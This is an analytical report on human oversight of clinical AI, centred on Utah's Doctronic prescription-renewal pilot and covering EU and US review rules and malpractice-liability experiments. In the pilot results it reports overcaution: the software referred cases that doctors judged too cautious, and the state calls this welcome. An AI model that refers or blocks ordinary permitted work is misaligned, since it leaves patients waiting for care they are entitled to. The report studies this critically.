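The software also has to refer a case when the information conflicts or the patient's condition suggests the drug is causing problems. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system. A renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

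The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. Doctors normally use blood tests to monitor patients on these drugs, and the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin.

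The agreement reduces the doctor's part in three steps:

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

News reports describe the steps differently. Becker's puts the threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in phase two. The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure before it moves to the next phase, such as how often the AI agrees with doctors, but sets no pass mark.

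Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, also described a doctor approving each renewal. Since phase one was meant to cover 250 patients, either few people have used the service or the state has kept full review longer than the plan required. The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October, and it can be extended once by up to a year.

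### What the first five months showed

The state published results in May. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and sent 28% to a doctor. Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious. The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests, on the assumption that a doctor who called a referral too cautious would have renewed the prescription.

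| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software referred the case | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The software and the doctors agreed on 848 requests. A program that renewed every request would have agreed with the doctors on 742, so high agreement is easy to reach in this task. More usefully, the second column shows that the software recommended renewing 65 of the 258 requests on which a doctor would have waited, or one in four.

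A second doctor then reviewed the 65 disputed renewals. At least one of the two doctors found the decision appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 that neither would have approved. But the second review could only raise the original 91% or leave it unchanged, because nobody rechecked the 655 approvals. Both doctors also judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so neither could know about a symptom it had failed to ask about.

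The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. These ratings suggest the errors were small, but they are the company's own, and a doctor had to approve every renewal before it could hurt anyone. The state has since begun an independent review. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to affect ordinary users.

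Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The system would then approve some of the 87 patients it referred needlessly, but also some of the 193 unless it got better at telling the cases apart. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the data sheet, in which the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it.

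### Missed medicines and missed warning signs

The argument for the pilot starts with patients who run out of medicine. The office cites estimates that link missed medicines to about 125,000 US deaths and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending each year. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and someone whose blood pressure tablets run out in that time may stop treatment.

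These numbers overstate what a renewal service could achieve. People also miss doses because they forget, feel unwell on the drug or decide they don't need it. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the medicine. That would be 37,500 of the 125,000 deaths, but some of those patients needed cheaper drugs more than faster renewals. Some people who use the service would have renewed in time anyway. After three months the office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

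The office's better argument is that a program that asks every patient about side effects and interactions might improve on how renewals are handled now. In ordinary practice, a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests and barely looks at recent tests. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone, and in Utah they can supply 30 days or the amount last dispensed. But the office concedes that it has little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals. It also concedes that a full medical record matters most in chronic illness, which is all the pilot covers, and that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient.

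On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. (A report carried by KSL dates their letter to March.) They objected that the board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They also argued that every renewal calls for a fresh review of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without that review can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

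Alan Smith, who chairs the board, gave KSL the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. The American Medical Association has made similar objections, and its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that medicine depends on judgment and context as well as on reaching an answer. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician can then work out whether the drug is the cause.

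This objection is strong when the AI replaces a visit, but weaker when it replaces a doctor who approves queued requests without speaking to the patient, since that doctor wouldn't hear about the rash either. The dispute therefore depends largely on how many Utah patients would otherwise have had a real visit, and neither side has supplied that number.

Utah refused to suspend the pilot, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answers the board's concern about phase one, but not its concern about the later phases. The American College of Physicians (2026) took up this point in June, arguing that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe to use without a doctor's review, and that the renewals doctors had questioned were a reason to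 keep doctors involved.

In May, in response to some of the criticism, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding safeguards for several other drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the software would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first supply would last 30 days, and at about day 90 the patient would have to see a physician and have a kidney function test. The visit matters because the answers depend on what the patient has noticed. Someone losing blood slowly from an ulcer may feel only tired, and could truthfully answer "no" to every question about bleeding.

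The office did not require access to the patient's full record. Doctronic would have to recommend that access or, failing that, a free video appointment, and write down the reason if the patient declined both.

### What 99.2% agreement can show

Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 496 of them (99.2%), but its leading diagnosis matched in only about 405 (81%).

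The diagnoses differed in about 95 visits and the plans in only four, so in roughly 91 visits or more, the study counted the plans as a match even though the software and the clinician disagreed about the illness. This will often be reasonable, because a cold and a mild case of flu need much the same care. It could also mean that the study defined a match loosely.

As with Watson for Oncology, agreement does not show who was right. Suppose the clinicians' plans were right in 90% of the visits. If matching plans are either both right or both wrong, the software was right in between 89.2% and 90.8%. The study would then show that the software was about as good as these clinicians on these patients, and both would have been wrong in about 10% of visits. This also assumes that the clinicians reached their plans independently. Patients on Doctronic's platform usually talk to the AI before they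 see a doctor. If the clinicians read its assessment first, they may have deferred to it in some of the visits where the plans matched.

Urgent care also differs from prescription renewal because the patient has a new complaint that the clinician has to diagnose. In a renewal, the diagnosis is usually settled, and the question is whether anything has changed over the past months to make the drug unsafe. A program could treat sore throats very well and still fail to ask a patient on a diuretic about her last potassium test.

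Even if none of the 500 plans contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 0.6%, by the 3 ÷ n rule used for the Kenyan trial. At any lower rate, the study would have had less than a 95% chance of including at least one serious error. If all four mismatched plans were serious errors by the software, the true rate could be as high as about 2%.

Renewals add up quickly. A patient with three drugs and 90-day supplies needs 12 a year, so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per renewal would give her about a 1.2% chance of an error each year. Utah's first two phases could easily miss a rate like that:

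| Patients reviewed | Upper limit if no serious error appears | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 (the company's study) | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 29% |

Becker's reports that Oskowitz has called the software "infinitely safer than a human doctor". No study of this size could support that claim, which would also require a count of the doctors' errors.

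### UpDoc and limits set in advance

UpDoc, the FDA-cleared insulin software, also lets a patient receive a dose instruction without a clinician approving it that day. According to FDA, a trained healthcare provider beforehand sets up a treatment plan for each patient in a web portal, including the type of insulin and the starting and maximum doses. The patient, an adult with type 2 diabetes, reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses by voice or text. A deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same dose for the same inputs, then calculates the dose within the provider's settings. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, describes the language model as a conversational layer around this algorithm.

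An invented plan shows how such limits contain an error. A doctor starts a patient on 10 units a day, allows a rise of 2 units every three days while morning glucose is above 130, and sets a maximum of 40. While the readings stay high:

next dose = the smaller of (current dose + 2) and 40

If the software records a spoken reading of 118 as 180, the patient's dose goes from 10 to 12 units. Reaching 40 units would take 15 wrong increases over 45 days. In that time, the patient may report symptoms of low blood sugar, or someone may notice the pattern.

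The limits protect the patient only if they are right for her. If the clinician types 400 instead of 40 for the maximum dose, the limit is too high to be useful. If the patient's kidneys start to fail, she will need less insulin, and a dose well under her old maximum can become dangerous. The clinician doesn't have to check each dose but does have to set the plan carefully and review it when the patient's health changes.

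This approach has evidence from a randomised trial, unlike Doctronic's renewals. Digital Health Insights cites a 2023 paper in *JAMA Network Open* in which patients using the technology reached their best insulin dose sooner, took their insulin more reliably and had better glucose control than patients under standard care. UpDoc's founders started the company three months after that trial, so the trial tested a forerunner of the cleared product. Part of the benefit may come from adjusting the dose every few days instead of at clinic visits, which a simpler program could also do.

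Utah has set limits too, but they are the same for every patient. The same drug list applies to a 45-year-old with healthy kidneys and an 80-year-old with failing ones. A renewal is also a yes-or-no decision, so a maximum dose can't limit the error when a renewal is wrongly approved. The state can instead shorten the supply, as it proposed for blood thinners, so that a mistake lasts 30 days instead of 90.

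The original doctor could set limits for each patient when she writes the prescription, such as allowing renewals for a year if a kidney test is normal after six months. Doctors can already authorise a year's refills at once, and Doctronic's own proposal cites an American Medical Association article reporting that this saves physicians two hours a day. This approach doesn't help people who have no doctor, the group for whom the state makes its strongest case.

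### How much an audit would find

In phase three, Utah would rely on its drug list, the software's own referrals and a monthly sample. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them each month contains a serious error. A doctor who reviews a random 5% has a 1 in 20 chance of seeing that month's error, so would take 20 months on average to find the first one. With a 10% sample, it would take 10 months. By the time a monthly review finds a bad 90-day renewal, the patient may have taken a third of the tablets.

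Random samples are much better at measuring common problems than rare ones. At the rates from the first five months, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would produce a renewal that a doctor would have held back. A 5–10% sample would include three to seven of these each month, enough for reviewers to notice within a few months if the number doubled. To find rare and dangerous errors, reviewers would do better to check every blood thinner renewal and fewer antihistamine renewals. The agreement also requires a quarterly analysis of referred cases, but most of those have already reached a doctor, and the dangerous errors are among the cases that the software did not refer.

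Utah's newer pilots have tighter terms. August AI will also renew prescriptions, and KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that it will have outside evaluators, better access to health records and a formula for rating the risk of each type of prescription. Nolla Health's app goes further than Doctronic's by writing first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 afterwards. After that, it says, they review at least 10% a month. Nolla met the medical board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

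Nolla also has explicit pass marks. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists them as at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physician and no missed "hard stops", meaning patients who should not get the drug and whom the app must refer immediately. Doctronic's recommended renewals would fail the agreement test if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91%) but pass if agreement with either doctor was enough (97%), so the 95% mark means little until the state specifies whose opinion counts.

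The second test is more relevant to safety, but 100 patients are too few for it. If five of them have a hard stop and the app catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients, because an app with that miss rate would catch all five about 5% of the time. The state could measure the miss rate more precisely before launch by testing the app on several hundred cases that all contain a reason to stop.

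## Rules on human review and liability for errors

Most law on clinical AI still relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Utah had to suspend some of its rules before Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions. European law lists what a human reviewer needs in order to catch mistakes, while in US law the reviewer's presence mainly affects how strictly the software is regulated. A patient may sue a reviewer who misses a mistake, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that the reviewer's defense is weaker if they overruled an AI that turned out to be right.

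### What the EU asks of designers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, reserves its main safety duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Designers have to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
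- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The designer can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For the 71-year-old man whose weight a nurse entered in the wrong unit, the product could simply show "176 kg" beside the recommended dose, where a doctor who has seen him would probably notice the error.

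The duty on automation bias is weaker than the others because it only concerns awareness. Training did not stop the physicians in Qazi's first trial from doing worse when the advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on the designer's duty, the Act does not deal adequately with product design and working conditions as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard it is to enforce awareness. An inspector can check that a manual contains a warning, but can hardly check whether a doctor was aware of the bias when reviewing a recommendation. It would be easier to enforce a duty to test reviewers with deliberately wrong recommendations and report how many they caught.

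### What the EU asks of hospitals

Article 26 covers "deployers", which include hospitals. A hospital must follow the designer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the hospital must suspend it and alert the designer.

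The duties in Article 26 of the EU AI Act would fill some of the gap in oversight after launch that earlier studies found. But the article doesn't explicitly require hospitals to give reviewers enough time. A hospital could appoint a well-trained doctor with full authority to override the software, but also assign her twenty other patients, leaving her little time to review its recommendations. The "support" that the article requires could be read to include enough working hours. The article also doesn't require hospitals to record whether the clinician accepted each recommendation, which an auditor would need to know.

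The European Parliament and Council's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also relaxed a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

### Which medical software the Act covers, and when

Medical software is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so most models that hospitals buy to give a prognosis or recommend treatment would be high-risk. Whether device law covers software depends on the purpose its maker states, so a doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a care plan may be using a system with no high-risk duties, although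 she could make the same mistakes with it.

The 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates and lists medical devices among the products in the second row.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
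| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act yet binds the maker or user of a sepsis model. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly stay exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). This deadline may cover some public hospitals.

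Medical devices may be exempted from these rules before the rules take effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving devices to another part of the AI Act. They would formally remain within the Act's scope but escape the high-risk requirements, and the Commission could later adopt specific rules for them (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*, 2026). Few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in that part, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament and the member states' governments did not move devices when they agreed on the amendment in May 2026 (Gleiss Lutz, *Healthcare and Life Sciences*).

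The proposal is still under consideration in a separate reform of device law. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both laws and asked the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. This is a negotiating position and has not yet changed the law.

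Device makers support the move. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* cites a company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples. Device law already requires the company to prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and the trade group argues that a second procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. This argument is reasonable for product testing but less convincing for Article 26, because device law mainly regulates manufacturers and has no close equivalent to the hospital's duty to appoint competent reviewers. The committee's request for oversight rules suggests that it sees the same gap.

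### When US decision support escapes device regulation

In the United States, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device at all. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
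- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A company can sell exempt software without showing FDA any evidence that it works. The fourth condition in effect replaces the agency's review with the clinician's. FDA's guidance lists what the clinician should be able to see, including a plain-language account of the software's data and logic, its test results, and any missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician would have no time to study this information. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify either.

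FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. In the 2022 version, FDA interpreted "recommendations" in the law as plural, so software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

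The experiments by Sivaraman, Spitzer and their colleagues gave no evidence that a list of options works better than a single answer, so the old rule may not have protected anyone. But the change lets more software onto the market without outside testing. The developer also has to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and a model that omits an appropriate alternative will wrongly indicate that there is none.

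The larger problem is that clinicians who can review the basis for advice may still miss its errors. Software that cites its sources, as in the dermatology experiment, could satisfy the fourth condition and still mislead physicians. The law's test is whether clinicians can see the reasoning, and no one has to measure how often they notice that it is wrong.

### Coverage decisions in California and Medicare

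Some states regulate who makes the decision instead of regulating the software. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide whether the care is medically necessary after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

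The California law specifies in more detail than the US device rules what the reviewer must consider, but it sets no minimum review time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report, and the system behind those denials was a simple matching program. Still, the case shows that a licensed doctor's signature is poor evidence that the doctor reviewed the claim.

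Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, began testing AI-assisted review of treatment requests in January 2026. The pilot, WISeR, covers New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Technology companies check requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. The software can help approve a request, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse one. If a doctor doesn't submit a request, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays.

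Having clinicians review the software's proposed refusals protects more against wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals, which is sensible if wrongful refusals are more dangerous. However, the payment terms are a concern because the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so a clinician who overturns a proposed refusal reduces the income of the company she reviews for. Medicare does also consider quality measures when it pays the companies, and patients and doctors can challenge refusals. Medicare would need to publish how often clinicians reject the software's proposed refusals, and how often the refusals they approve are later overturned, to show whether clinicians catch the software's wrongful refusals.

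The four sets of rules make different assumptions about the reviewer:

| | Time | Information | Competence | Freedom to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not mentioned, unless "support" includes it | She can interpret the output and knows the system's limits | The hospital chooses trained, competent people | She can override or stop the system |
| US device exemption | Enough, because urgent uses don't qualify | She can see the basis for the advice | Any health professional | Assumed |
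| California | No minimum | Patient's history and treating doctor's view | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | The decision is legally hers |
| Medicare pilot | No minimum | Records sent with the request | Licensed clinician | Her company earns more if Medicare pays for less |

None of these rules requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. They also all rely on her to disagree when she thinks the software is wrong, but she may hesitate if she expects a court to hold the disagreement against her.

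### Mock jurors and missed abnormalities

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 2026) describes experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In the first, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. The abnormality was either a brain bleed that led to irreversible damage or a lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers varied whether an AI had flagged the abnormality.

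When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

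Participants blamed the radiologist less often when they knew the AI's error rate. This is reasonable, because a flag from software that raises many false alarms is weak evidence. With the first Epic sepsis model, for example, a doctor who dismissed a flag was usually right. A juror who hears only about the one patient who did have sepsis might think the doctor ignored a clear warning.

The second experiment tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about the same kind of brain bleed, which the AI again flagged and the radiologist missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. After a single reading, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided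 with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) after two.

The patient was hurt equally badly in both versions, so participants were judging how carefully the radiologist had worked. The result gives clinicians a legal reason to form their own view before seeing the AI's. But this takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would also help a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality.

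### Mock jurors and an unusual dose

Legal scholars had warned that doctors would avoid useful AI advice if it departed from standard care, because courts favour standard care. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked a representative sample of US adults in March 2020 to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 milligrams or an unusual dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor either followed or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version.

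Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher score means less risk of liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side.

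The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, which makes it easier to see how much the AI's opinion mattered.

| Who judged | Dose given | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| | Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
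| | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| | Unusual | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
| | Unusual | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Participants therefore rated a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice as slightly more reasonable than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose (5.09 compared with 4.55). They may not have realised how dangerous such a dose could be, and no expert was there to tell them.

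Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. Three years later, Tacconelli and colleagues found the same general pattern among US adults, but the effect of agreeing with the AI was about two-thirds smaller. Some of the drop could be because the two studies recruited people through different survey companies. Among the Germans, the differences of 0.07 for laypeople and 0.24 for physicians could be due to chance. The physicians mainly penalised a doctor who gave an unusual dose after the AI had recommended the standard one, a choice many experts would criticise even if no AI were involved.

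These participants read a short story alone, online. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another, and most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury. Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict still influences a settlement. But the experiments are better evidence that people judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting an AI warning than of how often doctors will lose in court.

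### How fear of blame could produce compliance

Every rejected recommendation in these experiments turned out to be right. This is realistic for lawsuits, because a patient whose doctor rejects bad advice usually has no injury to sue over, so courts almost never see those cases.

Suppose a doctor has to choose between her own plan and the AI's, exactly one of them is right, and the wrong one harms the patient. If every harmed patient sues, her chance of losing a lawsuit is:

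risk if she follows = chance the AI is wrong × chance of losing after following wrong advice

risk if she refuses = chance the AI is right × chance of losing after refusing right advice

Suppose a doctor would lose a lawsuit 50% of the time after following wrong advice and 75% of the time after refusing right advice. If she thinks the AI has a 45% chance of being right, her own plan is better for the patient. But following the AI gives her a 27.5% risk of losing a lawsuit (55% × 50%), while refusing gives her a risk of about 34% (45% × 75%). With these figures, following the AI lowers her legal risk whenever its chance of being right is above 40%, but it is better for the patient only above 50%.

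The conflict arises only in close decisions. If the doctor is nearly certain that a dose is dangerous, refusing it is safer for both doctor and patient. Tobia and colleagues similarly argue that a high enough probability of harm should outweigh the legal incentive to accept the advice. Fear of blame is therefore more likely to affect a doctor's response to a doubtful vasopressin recommendation than to one of the extreme doses that doctors refused on the simulated ward.

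In radiology, a doctor can avoid making a decision by ordering another scan. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. An intensive care doctor setting an hourly dose can't do this, although she can ask a colleague.

In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study on psychiatry, physicians worried about the legal risk when their own assessment differed from an AI's. One asked how they would defend such a decision in court. Interviews cannot show whether this worry changes what doctors do.

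Hospital records show that radiologists came to agree with AI more often, but not why. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large US academic health system as it introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have started to defer to the software. Fear of lawsuits could also have contributed, but the study did not examine it. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them, so if fear mattered, it did not affect everyone equally.

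### Who should pay for an error

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move some of the liability away from doctors. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, describes an AMA brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. It argues that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have no control over much of how the software is built and deployed. The AMA's House of Delegates adopted a related policy on 9 November 2026. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* report its main points:

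- Physicians would use the tools as intended. The law would protect them if the AI then harmed a patient, and also if they chose not to use it or declined its advice.
- Developers and vendors would be liable for defective products. They would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors that result when they require doctors to use a particular product.

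The protection for declining advice addresses the problem in the jury experiments. In the calculation above, a law that protected only doctors who followed the AI would reduce their risk from following it to zero, so following it would always be their safest choice. Protecting doctors who decline the advice as well removes that pressure. But a doctor with full protection either way would have less legal reason to check the advice carefully.

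The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the doctor may be unable to verify the inputs. The policy fits this example well if the software doesn't show which data it used. It is harder to apply to the man whose weight was entered as 176 kilograms, because a nurse made the typing error, the software calculated correctly from that number, and the doctor could have checked the result. A court would still have to decide whether a dosing program that accepts such a weight without a warning is defective.

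Insurers and developers tend to put responsibility on the clinician. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* gives the malpractice insurer's view that a practitioner who signs off on an AI's mistake is liable for it. Following the software does not by itself meet the standard of care, and insurers expect notes that explain why the practitioner agreed or disagreed. AdvaMed, which represents US device makers, has asked FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and not to impose monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. Hospitals generally want developers to do the monitoring, because flaws in opaque software are hard for a hospital to find.

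Developers have already used the clinician's role as a defence. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. In the United States, a promise that the clinician decides can therefore help a company support an exemption from device regulation and shift the blame if a patient is hurt. The defence is fair if the clinician had the time and information to catch the error, but a licence agreement can't establish that she did. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

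Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, warns that British doctors, too, could be accused of negligence for rejecting good AI advice and become a "liability sink" if they follow bad advice. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, explains that product liability law in England and Wales generally does not cover standalone software, so patients generally can't use it to sue the maker. An expert group on AI and the law, however, says negligence law is flexible enough for courts to decide who owed the patient a duty and whose mistake caused the harm. The EU's revised product liability directive, by contrast, treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

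English courts may soon hear negligence cases involving AI. Sánchez cites Sokol's report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

A more radical proposal would make the AI's operator the healthcare provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, under which states would license companies to diagnose and prescribe without human supervision of each case. A patient who relied on the service would have a provider–patient relationship with it, so the company could not argue that a doctor should have checked the advice. To earn a full licence, the service would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. But if the state took more than 90 days to decide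 on its application, the company would automatically get a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.
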